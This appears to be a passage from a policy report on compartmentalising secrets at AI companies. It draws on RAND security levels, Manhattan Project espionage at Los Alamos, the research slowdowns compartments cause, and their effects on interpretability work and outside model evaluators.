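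Compartmentalisation helps more, because employees cannot pass on secrets they never learned. Suppose the company with 500 staff divides them into ten projects of 50 people. With a yearly recruitment risk of 0.2 per cent each, the chance of at least one recruit in a year is still 63 per cent. But each recruit knows the secrets of one project instead of ten, and Daniel's service would have to recruit someone in every project to learn them all.

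Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen, who is on a separate team that chooses training data, needs to know how the savings depend on the data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the full training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, the recipe team's leader sends her only a summary of what she needs.

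From level 3 onwards, each project has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, so the company no longer relies on the team leader's discretion. Someone cleared for the recipe writes Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system records the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and it carries a hidden marker that would identify Chen's copy if it leaked. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. The two teams work in separate secure buildings, and two people supervise the storage device that carries the summary from one to the other.

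If Daniel recruited Chen at level 3, he would learn how the recipe responds to different data but not how to reproduce it. He would do better to recruit someone on the recipe team. That person has to know the method to do the job, and neither codewords nor encryption can prevent them from explaining it. At best, a company can keep the number of such people small, which is difficult for algorithmic secrets because engineers across the company need to use a method before it can improve anything.

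Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show an engineer material from a project they have no permission to see. A company that limits which projects each employee can see therefore has to apply the same limits to what its AI tools show that employee.

### Los Alamos

The best-known argument over compartmentalizing research took place at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's scientific director, believed that scientists who couldn't discuss each other's problems would solve them too slowly. He held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff heard about work across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated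 it, and he kept stricter barriers between Los Alamos and the project's other sites.

At least two of the physicists were spying for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs had volunteered in Britain in 1941 and came to Los Alamos with a British team in 1944. Theodore Hall, who arrived from Harvard at 18, approached the Soviets later that year while on leave in New York. Both told the Soviets about implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium and set off a nuclear explosion. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

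Even without the colloquium, Groves's rule would probably not have kept implosion from Fuchs or Hall. Both needed to know about it, because Fuchs worked on the theory and Hall on experiments that tested it. Stricter compartments might have kept them from learning about other parts of the bomb and how the parts fitted together. That would have helped the United States somewhat, but implosion, the most valuable secret, would still have leaked.

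The case of David Greenglass shows how compartments can limit what a spy takes. He was an Army machinist at Los Alamos, and his wife and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, drew him into spying. His job gave him a much narrower view of the bomb than the physicists had, and the sketches he handed over were crude. Unlike Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists who also spied at Los Alamos, he was recruited through a close relationship, and he had the least to give of the three.

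Secrecy could also slow the laboratory's work. Richard Feynman, who supervised a group of young soldiers running calculating machines, later recalled that nobody had told them what their numbers were for. Oppenheimer obtained permission for Feynman to explain. By Feynman's account, the group had solved three problems in the previous nine months and went on to solve nine in the next three. The explanation cannot account for all of that improvement, because the group had also improved its methods, and Feynman, a gifted storyteller, may have embellished. But part of the improvement came from the soldiers' own ideas, which they could hardly have had without knowing what the work was about.

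Secrecy could also be dangerous. Staff enriching uranium for the Manhattan Project at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know enough about the bomb to understand how much uranium they could safely store in one place. To prevent an accident, Los Alamos had to send physicists, including Feynman, to warn them of a danger that the project's own rules had kept from them.

Los Alamos also imposed living conditions much like those in the highest level of the 2026 RAND scheme, which includes homes on or next to the secure site and travel restrictions. Staff lived behind a fence and censors read their mail, but Fuchs still met his Soviet courier in Santa Fe, about 35 miles away. An AI company would find such conditions harder to impose, because it has no war to justify them and its researchers can resign and join a competitor.

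### Lost time

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels of protection for algorithmic secrets to impose little burden. At level 3, staff would notice the constraints, and at levels 4 and 5 the company would have to fundamentally change how it works. Keeping people in a single compartment is especially awkward in AI, where researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. The report does not estimate how much time a company would lose.

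If compartments slowed research by a tenth, a company would fall about five weeks behind an equally capable rival each year. That delay could be worth accepting to protect a method that would otherwise stay secret for two years, but it would not be worth accepting for a trick that other companies will discover next month. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise companies to consider how long a secret will stay valuable before deciding how tightly to guard it.

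The most direct evidence from an AI company is a remark about OpenAI's tenting. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as SiliconANGLE reported. Teams found it harder to work together, and development slowed. The same person said that things later improved as OpenAI gave more people access to the particular projects they needed, but not to the others. This suggests some of these problems came from drawing the boundaries badly at first. But this is one anonymous account, and nobody has published a measurement of the delay.

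Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the 2025 restrictions also covered where staff could talk about sensitive work. The article draws on the same Financial Times report, so it does not confirm the story independently. Wilkins suggests that OpenAI may have been worried about Meta as well as China, since Meta was reportedly offering OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of up to nine figures. Compartments limit what a departing employee can take to a competitor as well as what a spy can take, so a company may have commercial reasons to keep them even if no intelligence service approaches its staff.

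Competition also discourages companies from accepting delays. Nevo argues that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. He proposes that the American government help develop the necessary hardware, buildings and vetting in advance, so that companies could adopt them quickly if their models became dangerous enough.

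### Safety research and outside scrutiny

Some safety research needs the access that these measures restrict. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and many of their tools read the weights directly. RAND notes that popular interpretability software would break its SL3 rules for this reason. The researchers could work freely in a room with an isolated network, but RAND would admit only 50 people to such a network, and the researchers would compete for places with the engineers who train the model.

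Thiergart and colleagues would allow interpretability work inside the weight enclaves but ban interactive coding there. Researchers often write a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to try next. Under the draft, someone must test and cryptographically sign every program before it runs in an enclave. If that took a day each time, a sequence of 30 small experiments that now fills an afternoon would take six working weeks. A company could shorten the wait by approving flexible tools once and letting researchers reuse them, but more flexible tools are easier to misuse.

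Researchers could also work on less sensitive models outside the enclaves, where the draft permits quicker experiments. This would protect the weights without slowing the researchers much, but they might miss a problem that appears only in the most capable model. A company that restricts access for security should therefore include safety researchers among those who need access, not only the people who make the model more capable.

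Outside evaluators face a stricter barrier. RUSI (2026) defines third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety or security by an organisation separate from its developer. RAND's SL4 rules would never allow third parties access to the weights or the protected system around them. An evaluator such as METR could still send questions to the model and study its answers, but for anything that depends on access to the weights, it would have to trust the company's results or ask its staff to run tests.

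Compartments can also keep a company's staff from noticing a problem. If one team knows how a model behaved in testing and another knows how the company plans to use it, both may fail to realise that the plan is unsafe. An employee who sees the danger may have signed a confidentiality agreement that covers the facts they need to report. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how quickly a disagreement about sharing information with an evaluator can become a disciplinary matter.

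The RAND schemes include some protection against this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower channels at level 2, before formal compartments begin. Under RAND's SL4 rules, companies tell staff whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official of giving someone illegitimate access to the weights. For safety concerns, a company could similarly name an outside evaluator or board member for each compartment, with whom that compartment's staff may discuss everything they know.
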